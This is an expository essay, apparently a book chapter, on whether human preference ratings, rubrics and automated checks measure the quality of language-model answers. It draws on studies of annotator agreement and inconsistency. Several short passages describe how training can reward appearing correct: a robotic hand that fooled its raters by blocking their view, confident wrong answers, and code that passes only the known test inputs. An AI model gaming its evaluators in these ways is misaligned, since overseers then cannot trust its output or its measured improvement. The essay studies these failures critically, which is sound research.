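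The 2019 annotators preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its author's own summary 97% of the time. Simple copying did poorly with the 2020 annotators on Reddit posts, as one would expect if better instructions and training stop annotators from relying on bad shortcuts. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the later study also excluded very short summaries, which tended to be poor, so copying was compared with better summaries.

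### From summaries to any request

Readers can check a summary against its source, but most requests to a language model don't come with one. Ouyang and colleagues applied training on human preference ratings to the full range of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted. About 57% of the requests in their data asked the model to write something or brainstorm, while only about 18% were classification or question answering, the tasks that automatic measures handle best. The test prompts came from customers whose requests were not used in training.

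Annotators preferred the answers of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. This is the best-known result in the field, but the comparison was partly unfair because GPT-3 was a base model. To help GPT-3, the researchers also tested it with example exchanges before the prompt, after two of them had each spent an hour looking for the best ones. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons and GPT-3 with examples in 71%.

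Two other comparisons better show what the ratings contributed. The full-sized InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size that had only imitated the contractors' example answers, so the ratings added a good deal to what the examples had taught. It also won 78% of comparisons with a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and 79% with one fine-tuned on T0. FLAN and T0 are large collections of standard language tasks with instructions, and each version had trained on about a million examples. The researchers suggest that such collections contain mostly tasks that are easy to score automatically, rather than the tasks customers bring.

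InstructGPT might have learned only the tastes of the 40 contractors who contributed to its training data. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired other annotators who had contributed none of that data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. However, the new annotators came from the same suppliers, so the test covers only a modest change of audience.

InstructGPT also improved somewhat on measures other than general appeal. On tasks that supplied their own source text, such as summarising, annotators found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. Most sizes of InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size, so annotators can like a model's answers much better even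 when the model is no more reliable.

Bai and colleagues put less effort into supervising annotators. They chose workers for the quality of their writing, never filtered them for agreement with the researchers, and updated the models about once a week with new comparisons. They also hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gave excellent answers. Crowdworkers preferred the model's answers to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers caution that this result may not carry over to real tasks and that nobody was trying to make the model fail.

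Nearly all of these results share a weakness, because annotators judged models that were trained to please annotators. Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem. Bai and colleagues found that training on ratings maintained or improved the scores of their two largest models on almost every standard test they tried, apart from a trivia quiz. Smaller models got worse. Training on conversational ratings also raised the scores of models specialised for programming, presumably because they followed instructions better. These results do not prove that the conversations were good, but they count against the suspicion that annotators were rewarding charm at the expense of everything else, at least in the larger models.

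### What averaging repairs

Annotators make plenty of mistakes. Defenders of ratings usually respond that a proxy only has to rank better answers above worse ones on average, and that careless errors mostly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons.

Suppose a share s of careful readers would prefer answer A to answer B, but annotators are distracted in a share e of comparisons and choose at random. The share of votes for A is then

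(1 − e) × s + e / 2

If 60% of careful readers prefer A, and annotators are distracted 30% of the time and vote at random when they are, A receives 57% of the votes on average. Distraction shrinks A's lead, but A stays ahead on average unless annotators are always distracted. Collecting more votes makes the lead easier to detect.

Now suppose that in the same 30% of comparisons annotators pick the longer answer without reading either, and that B is longer. A receives 0.7 × 60%, or 42%, of the votes and loses. Collecting more votes would only increase everyone's confidence in the wrong winner, because averaging removes errors only when they point in different directions.

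In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, a single annotator agreed with a researcher on 72% of comparisons between summaries, and the majority choice of three annotators agreed on 77%. If everyone involved, researchers included, independently picked the better summary 83% of the time, any two people would agree 72% of the time, since 0.83² + 0.17² is about 0.72. A majority of three would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. The measured figures are therefore close to what random error would produce. But "better" in this calculation means only what these people's judgments have in common, so the figures would be the same if all of them, researchers included, overvalued long summaries.

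Real annotators do share biases. For example, some workers often preferred answers with broken links to answers without them, and more workers of the same kind would have voted the same way. Lambert mentions that an answer's opening has an outsized influence on which answer people choose, and that people also tend to favour longer answers and certain kinds of formatting. He also observes that users of models that reason before answering can take a fast reply as a sign of lower intelligence, although they want their answer sooner.

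The reward model can also add a bias toward longer text that is much weaker in annotators. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries, then tested whether human judges and reward models preferred the edited versions. Overall, the larger reward model chose the improved version 83% of the time and human judges 84%. When the improvement made the summary shorter, though, the judges chose it 76% of the time and the reward model only 63%.

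Some disagreements come from different priorities rather than either kind of error. In one post from the same study, a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 dreads looking at wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law and is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions both problems but attributes to her a doubt she never expressed. The other is accurate but says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one. Asking 700 people would give a better estimate of how many readers value coverage over accuracy, but it wouldn't settle which a summary should put first.

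For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues doubted that more labels would solve the practical problem. They suggested asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst can often still agree that both faults are real.

### Why comparisons, and why crowds

The averaging argument is stronger for comparisons than for scores. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for scores from 1 to 10, which in principle contain more information. But many scores bunched around values such as 7 and 8, so a lazy worker could pass the quality checks by always entering a number in that range. The scores also drifted during training, because annotators got used to better text and raised their standards. Averaging doesn't remove this drift, since it affects all the annotators at once. The drift does much less damage to comparisons, because an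 annotator judges both answers by the same standard.

Comparisons from imperfect annotators are worth keeping. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the choices their annotators were least sure of, and separately the workers who agreed least with others. Neither change made the reward model more accurate, and dropping the unsure choices made it less accurate. They usually collected only one judgement per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Most of the averaging therefore happened when the reward model was fitted to thousands of choices about different texts.

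This can make the reward model a better judge than the people it learned from. On about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The sample is small, and the researchers suspected that it was unrepresentative, but the result fits their appeal to the wisdom of the crowd. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which the company's researchers had written, the reward model chose the intended answer 86% of the time. Another group had reported an average of 75% for people.

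Public voting extends the idea to anyone with a browser. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two models' answers and lets them choose one or declare a tie. Chess-style Elo ratings can turn these votes into a ranking, as Hugging Face's introduction explains. Voters need no training, and many can be careless without much effect on the ranking, as long as their errors don't mostly favor the same models. About 100 votes are enough to distinguish a 60% preference for one model from an even split at the usual 95% confidence level, but a 52% preference requires about 2,400.

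A large number of votes guarantees only a precise result. With a million votes, a developer can learn quite exactly which model visitors prefer, but averaging those votes does not show whether they prefer it for, say, its accuracy or its layout. To find out, someone has to compare the crowd's choices with those of informed judges on the same answers, as the summarisation researchers did on a small scale.

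Raters also find it harder to compare answers as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both answers in a pair were good. They give three possible reasons: subtle differences take more skill to judge, the training data contained few excellent answers, and two good answers are bound to be close in quality. Collecting more ratings per pair would help with the third problem, but the first requires more skilled raters.

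### Ratings in current training

Developers still buy human comparisons, in quantities that suggest they find them useful. Lambert calls preference data the engine of this stage of training and describes a typical purchase. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and deliver weekly batches of comparisons over six weeks. The buyer and supplier adjust the instructions during the first weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The data should visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week, but it doesn't always. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a finished model.

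The comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a similar one, because models write differently and a reward model is most reliable on the kind of text it was trained on. Old ratings therefore become less useful as models change, so developers collect new ones in rounds. Meta collected 14 rounds of ratings for Llama 2, released in 2023.

Many newer teams avoid the expense by using language models as judges or a reward model that somebody else has trained. When a computer can check the result, developers can also build comparisons without asking for an opinion. Lambert's example is a request for a short goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with g. A developer asks a model for the poem once with the rule and once without it, then records the first as the preferred answer. Training on the pair teaches the model to follow the instruction, even if a reader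 would enjoy the second poem more.

Nobody outside the companies can check how well current human ratings work. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how it collected the data. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public ones. Lambert adds that the other main use of paid human work is now writing training prompts and working on tasks at the limit of models' abilities, where judging an answer takes much more than being able to read it.

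## Three objections to ratings as a measure of quality

Experiments that support ratings mostly show that annotators prefer answers from models trained on ratings. Critics can accept this result and still question whether ratings measure quality. Some argue that ratings measure how good a text looks, others that they merge judgements developers should keep separate, and others that developers should check quality directly wherever they can.

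### Looking right and being right

Construct validity is social scientists' term for whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish it from reliability, which is whether the instrument gives the same result when nothing has changed. A plainly unreliable formula for computing teachers' effectiveness from pupils' test scores gave one experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

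A reliable measure can still be invalid. Some American health programmes chose patients for extra help by predicting what their care would cost, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would cost the most. But people with poor access to care cost less for the same illness. Jacobs and Wallach report that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, although the country's racial health disparities would suggest a higher share. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the programmes needed to predict patients' health needs instead.

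According to this objection, a rating may measure something other than quality, just as the cost of care may measure something other than the need for it. This can be true even if annotators agree with one another and a reward model predicts their choices well. Jacobs and Wallach also warn against validating one measure with another that shares its flaw. For example, a second group of annotators may confirm the first group's ratings because both groups worked in the same hurry.

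The usual explanation for why ratings would drift towards appearance is that readers notice fluency, layout and a confident tone within seconds, while checking whether a statement is true takes work. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) argues that annotators look for shortcuts and so rely on what they can see. When several annotators marked errors in the same answers, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The paper attributes the difference partly to the effort of checking facts. It also found that factual errors had little weight in overall scores.

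Pay can encourage annotators to judge by impression instead of checking. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that annotators paid per example have a reason to cut corners. At an invented rate of $1 per comparison, someone who judges by impression in three minutes earns $20 an hour, while someone who spends 12 minutes checking earns $5. Instructions can also encourage judging by impression. Annotators for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave a single score from 1 to 5 for overall quality and were advised to follow their intuition if unsure. That advice is reasonable for responses to open-ended requests, which they were judging, but would be poor for an encyclopedia entry.

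Some texts take too much work to check, even for conscientious experts. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied long research reports written by AI agents. A report may contain hundreds of claims, and verifying one can take hours. PhD-level specialists judged claims from reports in their own fields, without being told that the researchers already knew whether some of the claims were correct. The specialists judged 60.8% of those known claims correctly. Most of them contained errors planted to resemble real model failures, so the figure doesn't measure how well people check short answers. But it suggests that expertise and good intentions are not enough for the hardest texts.

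The objection that annotators judge a text's appearance rather than its quality is much weaker for fiction, because how a short story reads is most of what matters about it. An encyclopedia entry can read beautifully and still be wrong. Similarly, an annotator can see at once that a quiz program's code is tidy, but has to run it to learn whether it works.

Training could also widen the gap between ratings and quality. A model can raise its reward by being right or by seeming right, and seeming right may be easier. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who saw only a flat image. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of reaching for it, because they couldn't tell the difference. In text, the equivalent might be a wrong answer stated confidently.

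### One number for many judgements

An annotator who compares two entries weighs accuracy against clarity and length, but the rating records only the result. A simple comparison also loses the size of the difference. Casper and colleagues imagine answers of type A, which an evaluator always values at 1, and answers of type B, which the evaluator values at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when the evaluator overlooks their merit. The evaluator values B at 4 on average, four times as much as A, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so training on the winners favours A.

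Annotators may not be answering the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking the same person again won't reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent ratings. If annotators want different things from an assistant, a developer might personalise it, but if they have only understood a word differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions. Pooling ratings hides which of these has happened. It also combines the ratings of readers with different needs, such as an engineer and a student who want different explanations of the same code.

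In a more philosophical version of the objection, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers misdescribe their method when they say it aligns a model with human preferences. An annotator rating an answer to a stranger's request is usually judging how well it follows the instructions, or whether it is harmless, rather than reporting what she would like for herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, and a reader makes one when she calls something a good encyclopedia entry without wanting to read it. The ratings are therefore evidence about the standard the model should meet.

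They also argue that preferences would be a poor target even if annotators did report them. People's preferences change as they learn, vary with context, and can adapt to bad circumstances, so it is unclear which preferences an assistant should satisfy over months of use. Some preferences also conflict with other people's claims. In one example, most users say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories. This is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the model should generate the stories, and the paper suggests that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

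Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. They only sketch the norms for a general assistant, which they say should admit uncertainty about what a person wants, leave hard choices to that person, respect the person's deeper values as well as the immediate request, and consider other people's interests. The role matters for the pupil who wants a finished essay on Hastings, because a good tutor would help her write it and a good ghostwriter would write it for her.

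Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward combining several considerations can work well enough in a narrow task, such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people often know how they would trade time against comfort, or correctness against brevity. They object to extending such a reward to a general-purpose assistant.

Defenders of ratings can reply that someone still has to judge whether an answer meets the norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely grant this. They see training assistants on human judgements of ideal assistance as the practical route, and they accept that people must ultimately judge even formal theories of reasoning. Their argument changes the question annotators are asked, but it still relies on annotators to answer it.

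Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that developers should define a concept explicitly before deciding how to measure it, partly because people outside the field can then join the debate. For example, users can object more easily to a written rule that a summary should put coverage above accuracy than to the same rule when it exists only as a pattern in thousands of annotators' choices.

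### Checking instead of asking

If a program either works or doesn't, running it seems better than asking someone's opinion of it. *CAPE* (2025) takes this view further, arguing that what limits training after the base model is "not preference agreement but verification fidelity", meaning how accurately a check detects whether an answer meets its requirements. Averaging reduces random disagreement between raters, so *CAPE* goes too far when it also claims that more data cannot reduce the variance in human judgement. The case for checking answers doesn't depend on that claim.

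Suppose a developer uses verifiable rewards to train a model to write the part of the Hastings quiz that marks a reply. The developer writes four tests for a question whose stored answer is "William". The program should accept "William" and "william" with a stray space, and reject "Harold" and an empty reply. The model then writes eight versions of the program. A computer runs the tests on each version and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes all four, or 0 otherwise.

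If three of the eight versions pass, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. A common training method that Song describes, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each version's reward with the average for its group. In the simplest form, each passing version gets 1 − 0.375, or 0.625, and each failing version gets −0.375. Training then makes the passing versions more probable and the failing ones less probable, and the model moves on to another task. If all eight versions pass, or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model sometimes gets right.

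The same procedure works for a maths problem with a known answer, where the check compares the model's final number with the correct one. Neither case requires an annotator to compare answers or a reward model to predict a choice.

Accurate checks don't remove every distortion, because some come from the training algorithm. *CAPE* cites a finding that PPO can favour longer answers when the model fails. A penalty of 1 spread over 100 tokens is 0.01 per token, but over 1,000 tokens it is only 0.001, so training discourages long failures less strongly. *CAPE* counts this against preference-based training, but it could also happen when the penalty comes from a failed test.

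Most writing has no single test of quality, so developers can score it with a rubric. They break quality into criteria, assign points to each, and have a person, a program or, increasingly, a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. Here is a small invented rubric for the encyclopedia entry, applied to two entries.

| Criterion | Points available | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|---|
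| Names William as the winner and gives the date as October 1066 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Places his coronation in London on Christmas Day | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Treats the arrow in Harold's eye as uncertain | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explains "fyrd" to a general reader | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Has no more than 300 words | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Dividing by 10 turns the totals into rewards of 0.6 and 0.9. If the model wrote two more entries that earned 0.4 and 0.7, the group's average would be 0.65. Training would then make entry B, whose reward is 0.25 above the average, more probable and entry A, whose reward is 0.05 below, slightly less probable. A word counter can check the length, but the other criteria require a judge that can read.

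The rubric reflects several of its author's judgements of taste. If brevity were worth 5 points instead of 1, entry A would score 10 out of 14 and entry B 9, and training would favour entry A, which states the arrow as fact. Adding up points also lets small merits offset a serious error. Under the original rubric, an entry that met every other criterion but said Harold won would score 0.7, more than entry A. Making some criteria compulsory could prevent this. *CAPE* uses a stricter design that marks each requirement as pass or fail and corrects the passage that failed.

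The main reply to the case for checking is that people write the tests and rubrics, so these are proxies too. Wallach and colleagues say that scoring rules need validation, as annotation guidelines do, and that a rule shown to be valid in one setting may not be valid in another. A program that recognises only the four test inputs would pass the quiz tests and be useless. An entry could earn all ten points on the rubric and still be too dull to finish. If a language model applies the rubric, its scores need validating as well, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same measurement theory to these automated judges.

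Annotators also find it hard to judge separate criteria independently. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some answers that the model had written for a different request. The annotators rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression probably influenced their ratings on individual criteria.

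Still, a rubric has advantages over an overall rating. Its author can spend a day deciding what a good entry on Hastings needs and then apply that work to thousands of entries, while an annotator may have a few minutes for each. Anyone who disagrees with the rubric can see its points and argue for a change. A rubric suits the quiz program very well and the encyclopedia entry fairly well, but a checklist for the short story would miss much of what makes it worth reading. Writing and brainstorming made up more than half of the requests behind InstructGPT, so a developer who relied only on what a computer could check would have had little basis for judging much of what customers wanted.

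### What better annotation could cure

Some of these faults come from careless practice and others from the method itself. Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into "tractable" ones, which better practice could address, and "fundamental" ones, which only a different method could overcome. They acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp, and they base the sorting on their own judgement, with brief reasons, rather than on an experiment.

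They think haste and inattention can be fixed, because developers could improve working conditions and quality control. Developers could also choose and train annotators better, and show them all the information the model had. These reforms would address much of the argument about effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends fact-checking, expert annotators and access to sources to deal with fluent but wrong answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) let annotators consult search engines and the leading language models of the time, and discarded pairs they could not decide between.

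These remedies have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues worry about workers who let chatbots judge for them, which defeats the purpose of human oversight, and an annotator who is allowed to consult a chatbot may do the same. Discarding undecidable pairs does little to answer the objection that ratings merge different readers' judgements, because it removes some of the cases where readers differ.

Casper and colleagues classify two limits on human judgement as fundamental: people cannot evaluate sufficiently difficult work, and they can be misled. They cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, so giving raters more time may not be enough. But the DeepFact experiment suggests that the difficulty depends partly on the help people get. Over four rounds, AI agents challenged the existing labels with evidence and specialists ruled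 on the disputes. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Some of that gain may come from rechecking the same claims. Even so, the specialists were much better at deciding between two arguments than at checking claims alone.

Other problems that Casper and colleagues list as fundamental affect checks and rubrics as much as ratings. They say that no single reward function can represent a diverse society, and they regard this as a limit on AI alignment in general. A rubric also has to adopt somebody's criteria. Their list includes the trade-off between detailed and cheap feedback, and the risk that strong training against any imperfect proxy will exploit its flaws. Better annotation can reduce those flaws but can't remove them all.

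### Where evidence could decide

Supporters and critics of ratings agree that ratings contain both information and error. They disagree about how much error there is, what causes it and what would work better, and experiments can address most of that. A basic question is whether annotators have settled judgements at all. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when their preferences had been swapped. If that is common, it weakens both the case for ratings and the claim that annotators' disagreements reveal lasting differences between readers.

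How well ratings measure quality may vary with the task. Ghafouri and colleagues think ratings work when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. They expect many comparisons with a clear difference in quality to meet these conditions. Ratings might therefore distinguish a competent story from a bad one but do poorly at separating two confident accounts of a battle.

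| Question | Result that would favour ratings | Result that would favour an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Do annotators have stable judgements? | They make the same choices later and notice a swapped answer. | They often reverse their choices, which would favour checks over opinions. |
| Can annotators see errors? | Ratings fall when researchers plant serious errors in fluent text. | Ratings follow tone and polish, so they measure appearance. |
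| Why do annotators disagree? | Better instructions and more votes remove most of the disagreement. | The same groups keep making opposite choices, so one score merges different tastes. |
| Does the question matter? | People choose the same answers by preference as by a written standard. | Their choices change, so developers should decide on the standard first. |
| Do annotators speak for users? | Users with a real need prefer the same answers. | Users' choices depend on who they are and what they need, so one score is not enough. |
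| Do ratings add anything to checks? | Adding ratings to tests and rubrics produces work that people find more useful. | Tests and rubrics alone do as well, so developers should rely on them. |
| What happens when a model trains on ratings? | Well-informed judges see quality rise along with the ratings. | Ratings keep rising while well-informed judges see no improvement, so the model is learning appearance. |

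## Whether annotators have stable judgements to report

An annotator who prefers one of two entries on the Battle of Hastings in the morning might prefer the other in the afternoon, and a dataset that records only the first choice won't show the change. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the same person rarely rates an answer twice in widely used preference datasets, so most of the available figures describe agreement between different people.

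### How far annotators agree

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two annotators make the same choice. It flatters them, because two people tossing coins over pairs of answers would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose Ann and Bob each judge 100 pairs of Hastings entries (the numbers are invented).

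| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses A | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Ann chooses B | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

They agree on 37 + 36 = 73 of the 100 pairs. If they chose independently at the same overall rates, the expected proportion of agreement would be 0.50 × 0.51 + 0.50 × 0.49 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

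Kappa can also mislead, because it carries almost no information about the annotators when nearly every item deserves the same verdict. In a check of test materials for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but chance agreement at those acceptance rates is also 99.5%, so kappa was 0.

Agreement on preference ratings is typically around 73%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions, while *DMoERM* (2024) gives a usual range of 60–75%. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that their annotators agreed with the researchers on 73% of the training comparisons. The rate ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% in the best conditions.

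Researchers usually test a reward model on single votes, so disagreement among annotators limits its measured accuracy. With 73% agreement, the limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs of answers. If annotators split 84% to 16% on every pair, two of them agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and a model that always picks the more popular answer matches 84% of votes. If they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement is also 73%, but no model can predict more than 73% of votes.

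Annotators agree far more on some pairs of texts than on others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries that split annotators 11–11 and another on which they were unanimous. This variation makes a reward model's accuracy hard to interpret. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the annotators whose ratings they were trained on. If those annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, the models could have been close to the best possible accuracy or 12 points short of it, depending on how the disagreements were spread across pairs.

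A reward model can still learn from inconsistent votes. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* swapped the chosen and rejected answers in part of the training data and found that reward models were fairly robust to this on all the datasets tested. Noise may matter more once developers select strongly for high reward. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which used language models as simulated annotators, choosing the best-scoring answer from ever larger batches kept improving results when the labels had no added noise, but the gains didn't last when 25% of the labels were flipped.

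### Asking the same person again

Agreement of 73% could come from people with firm but different tastes, or from people who are mostly guessing. Asking the same person the same question again helps distinguish between these explanations.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether annotators repeat their judgements. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they knew what they had wanted. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

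A person can have a real preference and still repeat their choice only 68% of the time. Someone who chooses one of two answers with 80% probability, independently each time, will make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Some of the 24 changes may also not have been reversals, because participants could answer "about the same", and a switch to that option counted as a change.

People judge more consistently when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rescored pairs after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point. Different annotators also agreed more about similarity of form than of meaning. However, judging whether two texts are similar doesn't require deciding which is better.

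Annotators' individual habits can be stable even when a single judgement reveals little about them. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained why. The annotators' pairwise kappas were only 0.31 to 0.41. A classifier identified who wrote a single annotation 57% of the time, against 25% by chance, and 96% of the time when given 50 annotations from the same person. Much of that signal may come from how people write explanations, so the result doesn't prove that their preferences are equally distinctive, but it is evidence against treating all disagreement as random error.

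### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers found this problem long before people began rating chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion to report, and researchers call their answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results can change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

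The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem, which is that people construct some preferences only when asked for them, from whatever considerations come to mind. The classic evidence is an experiment on gambles that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971. Given a choice between a ticket with a 90% chance of winning $10 and one with a 10% chance of winning $90, many people choose the safer ticket but put a higher price on the long shot. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the prize. If both answers came from one fixed scale of value, people would put the higher price on the ticket they chose.

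A constructed preference still carries information. An annotator who picks the more detailed Hastings entry three times out of four has a weak preference for detail, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. With a non-attitude, there is no preference to learn, even if the annotator keeps giving the same answer.

### A greeting worth 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these patterns in PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which about 1,400 people scored answers from 21 models. They found 683 pairs of near-duplicate items that the same person had scored. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

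The responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs, and in 44 of those 65 they also came from the same model. The other 71 pairs contain different responses, which a consistent person might well score differently. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) notes that PRISM conversations open with an average of 3.75 answers from different models, so one person can score several answers to the same prompt without scoring any answer twice. The same problem may affect the paper's more striking finding that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which seems to rest on a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs.

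The researchers then sorted the 44 exact repeats into four categories.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
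| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, in this case an unsettled one | Agreement with a user's political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The suggested response depends on the category. Developers would drop or downweight non-attitudes, elicit constructed preferences more carefully, fix tasks that produce artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

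The 44 cases can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Sorting them also took judgement. The researchers classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to help decide the category, so their method produced some of that pattern. The ratings in each case share a prompt, response and model, but the earlier conversation and the rival answers on the screen may have differed. An annotator might therefore have good reason to rate "You're welcome!" 100 after good advice and 50 after bad advice.

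Even so, context seems unlikely to explain why the same polite greeting was scored both 10 and 100. This inconsistency probably does little practical harm, since developers don't need annotators to teach a model to greet people. It is more worrying that one person scored the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache 89 and 15, because people use assistants to answer questions like that.

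### When inconsistency changes the verdict

The argument that instability distorts the final result rests on a different dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They rated what users might ask, not the quality of any answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues first compared prompts that asked for much the same thing in different words. On three such pairs, 17% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But when the pair was two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 89% of people scored both within 15 points of each other.

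They then compared how widely each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with the variation in random sets of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. If inconsistency were only random error, the two halves should have had similar averages. The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict (harmful or not) on 18.6% of prompts.

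The headline percentage may be the sum of two separate results. In the appendix's simulated panels of five people, 17 verdicts flipped, or 11% of 150, when the panels came only from the consistent half, and another 11 flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half. The total is 28, or 18.7%.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Nobody scored the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues generated prompts at 11 levels of harm, so a person who distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones should give widely varying scores on that theme, and the method could count this as inconsistency. And 64% of the prompts came from the three middle levels of harm, where a few votes can change the verdict. Ratings of ordinary answers, many of which are plainly good or bad, would probably change less often.

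### Scores against comparisons

Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers gave different answers when they chose between bets and when they priced them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found a similar inconsistency between scores and comparisons of AI answers. One group of 13 annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the same answers in pairs. The researchers converted the scores into comparisons by treating the higher-scoring answer as the winner.

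The two formats gave the same result in only 41% of 500 cases. They produced different winners in 14%, and in the remaining 45% one produced a tie and the other a winner. Where both produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

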